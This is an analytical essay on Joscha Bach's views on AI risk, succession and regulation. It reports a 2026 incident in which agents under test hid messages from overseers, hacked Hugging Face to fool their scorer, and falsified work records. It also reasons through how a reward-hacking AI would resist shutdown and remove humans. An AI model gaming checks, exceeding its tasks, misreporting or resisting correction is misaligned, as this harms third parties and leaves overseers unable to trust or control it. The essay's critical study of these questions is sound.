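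Trazzi's main objection was that a failure with AI could forfeit a future of enormous value, so even a small improvement in the odds of success would justify decades of waiting. When Bach compared AI to the arrival of photosynthesis, Trazzi said that a sensible microbe would not press the button if doing so had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Bach answered that stopping progress would make a world full of suffering permanent, but Trazzi said he did not want to stop progress permanently. Much of Bach's case against delay is a case against a permanent ban.

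### What he does fear

Bach called it possible but "not super likely" that AGI would deliberately wipe out humanity. When Trazzi asked for his "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, Bach said it was 1 on a long enough timescale. He gave no figure for the next hundred years and doubted that the question made much difference, since even in the best case humanity will evolve into something people today wouldn't recognise or care about. Trazzi also asked whether a 90% or a 99% chance of survival would be enough to go ahead. Bach replied that nobody can prevent AI anyway.

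His one general reason for optimism was that evolution mostly produces more complexity, complex systems tend to reduce friction, and suffering and violence are kinds of friction. This argument is weak, and his own description of the planet as a factory farm counts against it. Factory farms are complex and run smoothly for their owners, but the animals still suffer.

Bach fears that, by default, people will first get "stupid AI". He compared current systems to golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend that carry out whatever instructions someone puts under their tongue. A system with the wrong instructions could make things worse and be hard to stop. He wants AI that can question itself and understand the conditions it shares with other agents.

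He also worries that AI will emerge in the middle of a conflict. Systems fighting people and each other for resources might never get the chance to work out whether they should cooperate, and the planet could be "basically formatted" before anything interesting grew back. A race between companies or countries makes this more likely, which could be a reason to coordinate a slowdown, but he proposed a research initiative on conscious AI instead.

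### Rules he would accept

Bach supports some precautions. He told Trazzi that it would be unwise to "wake up the internet" and hope for the best. He would begin with something small, perhaps an AI with a cat's abilities, under safety protocols like those in biotechnology.

Bach accepts some regulation. He would give adults wide freedom to use language models, as they have with books and films, but set rules for particular settings such as schools and banks. A model that advises a bank's customers, for example, should stick to banking and keep their data safe. If he were US president, he would first require lawmakers to name a measurable benefit and a deadline for every new law, perhaps six months or five years. The law would lapse if it missed the target, and lawmakers who ignored better knowledge might face penalties.

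Bach blames European data protection law for the cookie banner, which annoys everyone and doesn't stop companies from leaking data. He also attacked a proposed European ban on AI that models emotions, because such AI could help people monitor their own mental states. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions. This is closer to regulating each use separately, as he recommends, than to the blanket ban he feared.

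A lapsing law would suit harms that are frequent and easy to count, but it would work badly for rare disasters. If five years pass without a disaster under a rule against dangerous experiments, nobody can tell whether the rule worked or there was nothing to prevent.

### When the harm arrived

Bach wants regulators to wait until they can point to actual problems, as they did with the internet. Such a problem arose in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging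 Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that OpenAI later reported agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

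This fits Bach's picture of the golem rather well. The agents had a goal they couldn't reach honestly, and they pursued it without considering whether they should. But his policy of waiting for harms works only if people notice a harm in time and can repair it. That is usually true of car crashes, which are obvious and affect a few people. In this case, the developer missed an attack by hundreds of its own agents. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

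Bach could say that his approach worked. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and regulators now know much more about what to require, such as better isolation and monitoring of agents. By his own standard, there is now a case for rules on both. But counting on the next failure to be as informative and as limited would be risky.

### Safety training and green teams

Bach is harsher about the safety work that companies already do. Many have red teams, which look for ways a product could cause harm. He told The Inside View that every company with a red team also needs a green team, to work out what people lose if the company blocks a use of its product. He argued that a red team for the early internet would have found so many dangers that the internet would not exist.

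Bach gives the example of a sick dog whose vets had no diagnosis. The owner described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which suggested one. The vet agreed, and the dog survived. Bach said the chatbot later refused to give such advice. He was recalling an anecdote, so it can't show how often refusals do harm, but it illustrates a kind of harm that a red team has little reason to look for.

Trazzi pointed out that companies make their models polite to protect their own reputation and funding. Bach largely agreed. He thought OpenAI was trying to placate the press and critics, and that this made its product worse without making it safe. When Trazzi asked what share of AI money should go to safety, Bach asked how much the film industry should spend on making films safe. The comparison holds only if the worst an AI can do is spread bad ideas, so it doesn't fit an agent that can break into a company's servers.

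Bach's deeper objection is to training a model by penalising it for forbidden answers, which may teach it to hide things without teaching it why anything is wrong. He said that people lie because they fear punishment, as well as to gain an advantage. Trazzi replied that all training applies some kind of pressure, as raising children does, so developers have to find the right kind.

The Hugging Face agents' behavior gives Bach some support. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to avoid a penalty, much as Bach would predict. However, the penalty they expected was a failing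 score on a hacking test, so this isn't evidence that training models to refuse dangerous requests makes them dishonest.

### Could AI help someone make a pathogen?

In 2023, Trazzi asked Bach whether he worried that AI would help people design new viruses. Bach was more worried about reckless scientists. He said that the relevant papers were already public and that a chatbot's answer was worse than the papers. In his view, the hard part was building a laboratory and getting the procedures to work, which takes great dedication and practice. Trazzi warned that models might be much better by 2025.

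Hong and colleagues have since tested part of this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks, even though leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. So Bach was right that practical skill was a real barrier, and it remained one for longer than Trazzi feared.

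But the trial tested novices, and someone with training might get more help from a model. Models have also improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons. This precautionary judgement is weaker evidence than a trial, but it concerns a much newer model. Bach's claim was about chatbots "at the moment", and it would be a mistake to rely on it now. He generally supports open source, with one exception: he said openness is a bad idea in the development of pathogens.

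### The Lebowski theorem

Bach's best-known argument about AI risk began as a joke. Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. Bach replied in a tweet that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function", which is the part of a system that scores how well the system is doing. The argument is called the Lebowski theorem, after *The Big Lebowski*, a film about a man who prefers to take it easy. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* notes that the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in a 1971 novel, in which a clever machine does its job only if that is easier than getting out of it.

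*The Lebowski Theorem*, a blog post that restates the argument charitably, also gives the usual objection, which is that an AI will judge any plan by its current goals. A chess machine that really wants to win at chess gains nothing by editing the counter that records its wins. Bach's defenders answer that the developers rewarded the counter, so the machine has no reason to care about anything else. They add that a machine that understands so well what "winning" really means should also understand an instruction not to cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that a single mistake by developers could be enough to cause one.

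If Bach is right and the AI hacks its reward, its owners would turn it off within days, as a commenter on the same post points out. An AI whose goal is to keep receiving reward therefore has to protect itself. In an invented example, it collects one unit of reward a day and then faces a 10% chance of being switched off, so its expected total is 1/0.1, or 10 units. Reducing the daily risk to 0.1% raises the expected total to 1,000. Backup copies, money, a private power supply and control over the people near the switch would all help. An AI whose only goal is to reach the maximum reward once has no such incentive, so the theorem is reassuring only for that kind of system.

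The Hugging Face agents are a useful test, even though they were not superintelligent and tried to fool an outside scorer rather than rewrite their own reward functions. Faced with tasks they could not do, they looked for a way to cheat, as Bach would expect. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. Wijk and colleagues believe these codes would have been enough, because OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents suspected. But the agents weren't sure that their cheat would count, so instead of becoming idle they kept going, and eventually attacked another company to get information about the scorer.

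### His forecasts

In 2023 Bach said AGI could arrive "any day now" or take 80 years, though he leaned towards the next few years. In 2024 he told the podcast Manifold that he had never really had a timeline, because nobody can put a date on something they don't know how to do. As a child he had taken for granted that AGI would come in his lifetime. He expected AGI to use a different algorithm from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but admitted there was no proof that transformers weren't enough.

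Bach's range, from tomorrow to 80 years, is so wide that it is almost impossible to get wrong. By July 2026, language-model agents were dividing up research projects among hundreds of participants for days without human direction. This supports his leaning towards the early end of the range, but counts somewhat against his expectation that AGI would need a different algorithm.

Bach said in 2023 that self-driving cars would probably have to be AGI "in some sense", or at least smarter than horses, to reach 99.99% reliability. He didn't say what the percentage measured, so nobody can check the figure exactly. But Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver and can do little except drive, so reliable driving seems to need much less general ability than he thought.

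### Between the doomers and the accelerationists

Bach once called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". He told Trazzi that he expects machines to become smarter than people and take over many human decisions, which some would call doom, but that he expects them to make those decisions better than we do. He shares the accelerationists' dislike of delay, but unlike the most enthusiastic of them, he doesn't assume that whatever AI the market produces will be good. He also thinks the most important safety research, on AI that can share purposes with people, isn't happening.

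His later statements on regulation are a little milder. The Recursive's *Joscha Bach on Avoiding the Dot-Com Trap in the Age of AI*, a 2025 interview from a conference in Vienna, mentions the pause letter in raising the question of whether AI might become too powerful to control. Bach described a choice between empowering people with the technology and playing it safe while it reaches them slowly. If the internet's designers had prevented every danger in advance, he said, we would have only teletext, the pages of plain text that televisions used to display. He expected AI to solve most of the problems it creates, with more of the pressure coming from users and companies than from governments. But he also said that regulation "will be necessary", as long as regulators weigh the harms it prevents against the benefits it prevents.

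He has also become more willing to grant that the case for doom is coherent. In an undated interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AGI, Consciousness, and the Evolution of Intelligence*, he outlines the argument that humans are breeding a successor that will compete with them for space and resources, and says it "seems to make sense". But his gut feeling is that the real story is far more complicated, which may well be true but doesn't rule out a bad outcome.

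Bach's view has changed most clearly on who should be in control. In 2023, Trazzi asked him whether he might ever support a delay, and Bach wondered whether AI wouldn't have better opinions on the matter than people. In Vienna two years later, he said he would prefer "a world in which we stay in charge", with AI as an extension of ourselves.

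## Would it be bad if AI replaced us?

Bach thinks AI succession, in which AI takes over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence on Earth, would be acceptable if the successor were conscious and could work out for itself what is worth doing. Most of his argument comes from the 2023 interview with Trazzi for The Inside View. By 2025 he was saying that he would prefer people to stay in charge, so he is better read as arguing that succession could be good than as wanting to bring it about.

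### Identity, death and uploading

Bach regards the self as a character in the brain's simulation, and he thinks the character's identity over time is a useful fiction. The person who wakes up tomorrow will remember today and have to live with today's decisions. A brain that treats today's person and tomorrow's as one can learn, because it can trace a good or bad result to the act that caused it. But Bach thinks nothing deeper connects them. Deep sleep interrupts the person every night, and each morning "a new person is created in your brain". In 2026 he similarly told Rutt that the universe has room for a particular "me" only for a moment, and then for another. He told Trazzi that someone who gives up the fiction loses the fear of death.

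This also makes him relaxed about uploading, or moving a mind onto a computer. He says people are already "uploaded on a monkey brain", and that leaving it might not require making a copy. Two people who respond closely to each other's feelings can have experiences that neither could have alone. Bach imagines a much faster connection of this kind between a person and an "empathetic AI". The person's mind would spread partly into the new hardware and eventually run mostly there. This is speculation, and he doesn't say how anyone would build it.

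As a human being, Bach sees himself as part of a family line. He is content to be mortal, as he says his parents are, because the next generation carries on. But he can also think of himself as a consciousness that runs on a human brain but could run on other things. Evolution adapts a species by replacing its members, which he finds horrible. A mind that could edit its own code could adapt without dying, and might be able to stop suffering. He therefore cares most about whether conscious agency continues, and less about whether it stays human.

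Trazzi read out a tweet in which Bach wrote that he did not want to die, but wanted even more for "our mind children" to live, because they would be more lucid than people. Trazzi asked whether he cared about them more than about his actual children, and Bach said he cared about all his children. Trazzi also asked whether he would let his wife and children die so that a thousand AGIs with richer experiences could exist. Bach replied with a story about microbes and never said yes or no.

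Bach did give a straight answer when Trazzi offered him $10 to let someone kill his dog, after which everyone in the family would forget that it had existed. He refused without giving a reason, but the obvious one is that the dog would lose the rest of its life. That reason applies to people too, even if the person who wakes up tomorrow is only loosely the same as the one who went to bed.

### The microbe's dilemma

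Bach imagines a microbe living before photosynthesis, when life consists mostly of thin films and organisms that feed on chemicals around undersea vents. The microbe foresees photosynthesis and wonders whether to delay it for a few billion years, because it will displace so many of the microbe's kind. If the microbe had succeeded in delaying it, there would have been no plants, no animals that eat plants, and no people. Bach thinks a world without AGI would be similarly impoverished. He also thinks humans may be holding back better forms of life, much as the dinosaurs held back the mammals.

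The story is a good answer to anyone who assumes that whatever displaces us must be worse. But the people telling it descend from the winners, and as far as anyone knows the losers had no experiences or plans. The old organisms were also displaced without going extinct, since, as Bach points out, some still live around the vents. And plants turned sunlight into food for other creatures, whereas an AI might keep the energy for itself.

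Bach requires that the successor be conscious and able to question itself and understand the conditions it shares with other agents. When Trazzi asked whether people should leave decisions to AI, he said, "Only if we make the AI right." In his view, a planet run by unconscious machines would have lost what mattered. But he has no test for consciousness yet, and he thinks a machine can describe experiences without having any. People could hand control to an unconscious machine by mistake, and there might be nobody left who could notice.

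### God and the longest game

Bach wants AI to align itself with God rather than with humanity, which he called "transient and egotistical and stupid". He doesn't mean anything supernatural by God. He thinks gods exist in the same way as selves, as models of an agent that brains run and act on, except that a god runs on many brains instead of one. His example is the Dalai Lama, whom he describes as a form of government. When one holder of the office dies, advisers choose another and teach him who he is, partly from journals that earlier holders left. Similarly, when people try to act together as well as they can, their group begins to behave like an agent, and each member can imagine what that agent would want.

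Bach sees God as the best agent that could emerge in this way. He credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, and still described God as the best form of collective agency when he spoke to Rutt in 2026. This agent plays the "longest game", meaning it acts as if it had to live with the other players indefinitely. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he contrasts this with cancer, which plays a shorter game than the body it grows in, and usually destroys that body and dies with it.

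He mentions an exception, the infectious cancers that spread among Tasmanian devils. These can outlive the animal they kill because they can spread to another one. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would likewise not need to keep people alive in order to survive.

Bach also prefers God to humanity because he doesn't want to lock in "our primitive current state". But aligning AI with human values need not do that. In discussing the worry that alignment gives people too much control over the future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that human values already include pluralism and tolerance of values unlike our own.

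### When patience isn't enough

Bach explains the longest game with the prisoner's dilemma, the same trap he sees in the locust swarm. One remedy is a regulator, such as police enforcing a speed limit. No human police force could regulate an AI far stronger than people, so Bach needs another remedy. If the game repeats without a known end, he says, "you should basically never defect".

An invented example shows when that is true. Two players each earn 3 a round if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other. A player who betrays a cooperating partner earns 5, and the partner gets nothing. Each player cooperates until the other betrays, and then retaliates in every later round. Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, so that 0 means not caring about it at all and 1 means caring equally. The totals are:

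cooperate for ever: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

betray now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d / (1 − d)

At d = 1/2, both come to 6. When d is higher, cooperation yields more, so patient players have a reason to cooperate. They don't have to live forever, since d can be the probability of another round. But patience doesn't guarantee cooperation, because betrayal is still the best response if each player expects the other to betray every time.

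If one player can remove the other while betraying it, and still earn 3 a round alone, its total is 5 + 3d / (1 − d). That is 2 more than it would get by cooperating, for any d. Retaliation no longer deters it, because nobody is left to retaliate. If it would earn only 2 a round alone, cooperation survives when d is at least 2/3. So cooperation requires the stronger player to be patient and to keep gaining something from the weaker one's presence.

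Playing the longest game can even make things worse. Suppose the stronger player loses a whole round's income by removing its partner, but then earns 4 a round because it no longer has to share land and electricity. Removal is worth 4d / (1 − d), which exceeds the value of cooperation once d is above 3/4, so only a far-sighted player would remove its partner.

### Love without a bargain

Bach acknowledged this problem in another podcast conversation, saying that an AI that dealt with people only through force or trade would probably conclude that it didn't need them. It might see no reason to leave them fields to grow food when it could cover the land with solar panels. His answer is love, by which he means discovering that someone else serves the same larger purpose. Such love can exist between a mother and child, friends, or strangers who find the same thing sacred.

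He takes this from Aquinas as well. Temperance, justice, prudence and courage are good policies for any rational agent, even one with no feeling for others. Bach reads faith, love and hope as further policies for agents that want to form a larger agent together. These agents have to commit to the larger one, find others who serve it, and invest in it before it can give anything back.

An AI that loved people in this sense would want them to take part in a shared project. The payoffs in the example would then no longer match what it wanted, and it would have no reason to remove anyone. But somebody still has to produce an AI that shares the purpose. Evolution has prepared mothers to love their children, so they do not usually have to reason their way to it. Bach's favourite example of a friendly autonomous creature is a cat, and he says that cats get along with us partly because otherwise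 they would have to find their own food. He needs a way to make an AI share the purpose even if it does not depend on people.

### Would liberated minds agree?

Bach thinks reason alone could lead different minds to the same values. He expects that if he, Trazzi and Yudkowsky each moved into a machine, had all human knowledge and could freely rewrite themselves, they would arrive at "a shared perspective that will be pretty much the same". In his view, their values differ now because each has a particular body, history and set of delusions. A mind free of these would see which values work in the long run and adopt them. His example is the film hero Conan the Barbarian, whose greatest pleasure is to crush his enemies. That suited a barbarian warrior, but it is a poor choice today because it wouldn't work out for the person who held that value or for anyone else.

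Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the main objection. It holds that almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals to have. An AI that wants to catalogue beetles and is free to rewrite its own goals would judge a rewrite, like any other plan, by how many beetles end up in the catalogue, so it would have no reason to start wanting something else. It would agree with other intelligent minds that survival, knowledge and resources are useful. Bostrom expects this agreement too, and it is part of what worries him, because minds that all value resources may fight over them.

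MicroPsi raises the same difficulty, because its agents cannot directly change the needs that determine what counts as success. Bach's liberated minds can change everything, including their needs, but they must have some standard for choosing new ones. If a mind uses its old needs as the standard, where it started still matters, and if it has no needs left, it has no reason to choose anything.

A debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira centered on the same disagreement. His guest, who goes by Lumpenspace, argued that a superintelligence would not fill the world with paperclips because that would be boring. In Bach's model, however, boredom comes from a need for exploration, so an AI without that need could make paperclips forever without getting bored.

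History doesn't clearly support Bach's convergence either. He told Trazzi that groups which failed to conquer or absorb others were displaced, and that everyone alive descends from those who displaced them. If that is right, cruelty has sometimes worked fairly well as a long-term strategy.

However, Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. An AI that learned from human culture might well come to care about people. Bach can reasonably hope for that, but he cannot count on intelligence to produce it.

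### The debate with Connor Leahy

Two months before the Trazzi interview appeared, or thereabouts, Bach had argued about much of this with Connor Leahy.

The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released the conversation, MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023), in June 2023. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and led the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026. According to the podcast Modern CTO, he now suggests banning superintelligence outright.

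Bach said that AGI would very likely arrive within his lifetime, and called it one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science. He compared civilisation to a playful, irresponsible child who feels no duty to survive. He argued that general intelligence comes from civilisation rather than from individuals, who could achieve little of it alone. He said AGI might spread into every part of the world, including human minds and bodies, and could live in harmony with people if the two developed a shared purpose. He thought global control of AI was unrealistic and was unsure which future was most likely.

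Leahy began by saying that he did not want his mother, Bach, the host or himself to die. He cared about his friends and family having a great time, not about the unfolding of efficient thermodynamic processes. He thought that any intelligent species that cannot coordinate ends in ruin by default. Superintelligent systems might coordinate very well with each other, but against humanity. This fits the invented game above, since AIs that can punish one another have a reason to cooperate with each other, but not the same reason to cooperate with people who can't punish them.

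Leahy made the argument more generally in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), released the same week. He said that a very intelligent system with almost any goal will by default disempower others who are in its way. He still held this view in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), where he said he expected a more intelligent species to win if it wanted our resources.

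Bach and Leahy wanted much the same future. Leahy said that living side by side with a "beautiful nice AGI" would be awesome, but that the world was not heading there by default. He told Bach that a good AI "doesn't happen by magic", and that if nobody works out how to build one, "you die, Joscha, you die." He thought people could change course with enough time and effort, and that regulation was worth exploring.

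Trazzi later read this out to Bach, who replied that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway. He then agreed that good AGI would not arise unless somebody made it. He thought plenty of people were already worrying about AI, but too few were working on AI that could share purposes with us. This concedes Leahy's main point, because if good AI depends on research that too few people are doing, it is not the default outcome.

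### Are values just preferences?

Bach and Leahy also disagreed about what an AI should be aligned with. According to the summary in MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), Bach argued that individuals determine their own values, so nobody can formally specify "human values" for everyone. Leahy thought it would help to find the values and priorities that most people endorse, even if they disagree about the rest.

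Bach later told Trazzi that Leahy treats preferences as fixed, which means people can only negotiate when their preferences clash. But nobody can justify theft by saying, "I steal because I like chocolate," and people can change what they want. For example, a parent who dislikes going to the dentist learns to want to go because the children need it. Bach concluded that values have to come from understanding one's situation and the consequences of one's choices.

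Trazzi thought this was unfair to Leahy, whose claim was more modest. If a moral theory implies that Leahy should sacrifice his mother, he takes that as a reason to look for another theory. Bach's dentist example doesn't refute this, because the parent gives up one preference for something they care about more, the children's health. The parent can learn how to protect the children from facts about teeth, but those facts aren't why the parent cares about them.

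Bach came close to admitting this when he talked about food. He has been a vegetarian since he was 14 because he doesn't want cows to suffer needlessly, but he said he has no rational argument that others should put animal suffering above their own nutrition. He would also eat cows if he needed to to survive. An AI with the same attitude would be kind to people only as long as kindness required little sacrifice.

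Bach has better support for the narrower point that human preferences are a doubtful target for alignment. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that technical proposals often assume AI should follow human preferences, and they question that assumption. A Stanford course page on alignment mentions the alternative of giving each system standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders have negotiated. This would avoid treating every preference as final, without requiring anyone to know what God wants.

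### Everyone dies anyway

Bach's remark about his own death is a poor answer to Leahy. Trazzi said it was weird to argue that we needn't care about humanity because every human dies. Bach denied making that argument and said he meant that humans are one kind of animal and could become something else. But that does not answer a warning that AI might kill the people who are alive now.

Dying at 80 is also very different from dying next year. If the average person has 40 years left, an AI that killed all eight billion people would take away about 320 billion years of life. Bach accepts his own death because his children will outlive him, but they wouldn't if AI killed everyone. He says his parents are content to die once they have done what their generation had to do. But most people alive today have not finished, nobody has asked them, and Bach can't give up their futures for them.

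Saying that the mind children would carry on does not help enough either. Most people would not accept killing a family so that a happier one could have the house. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued much as Bach does that personal identity is not what matters, and he found this consoling about his own death. He still thought it would be far worse for everyone to die than for 99% of people to die, because of the future that would be lost. A conscious successor might save much of that future, but the people it killed would still have lost the rest of their lives.

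Bach has a much stronger case for a gradual succession. If people slowly merged with machines, or had fewer children while their AI descendants flourished, and each generation freely chose the next step, nobody would have to die early. Someone from today might find the result alien, as a medieval peasant might find us, but that alone would not make it a catastrophe.
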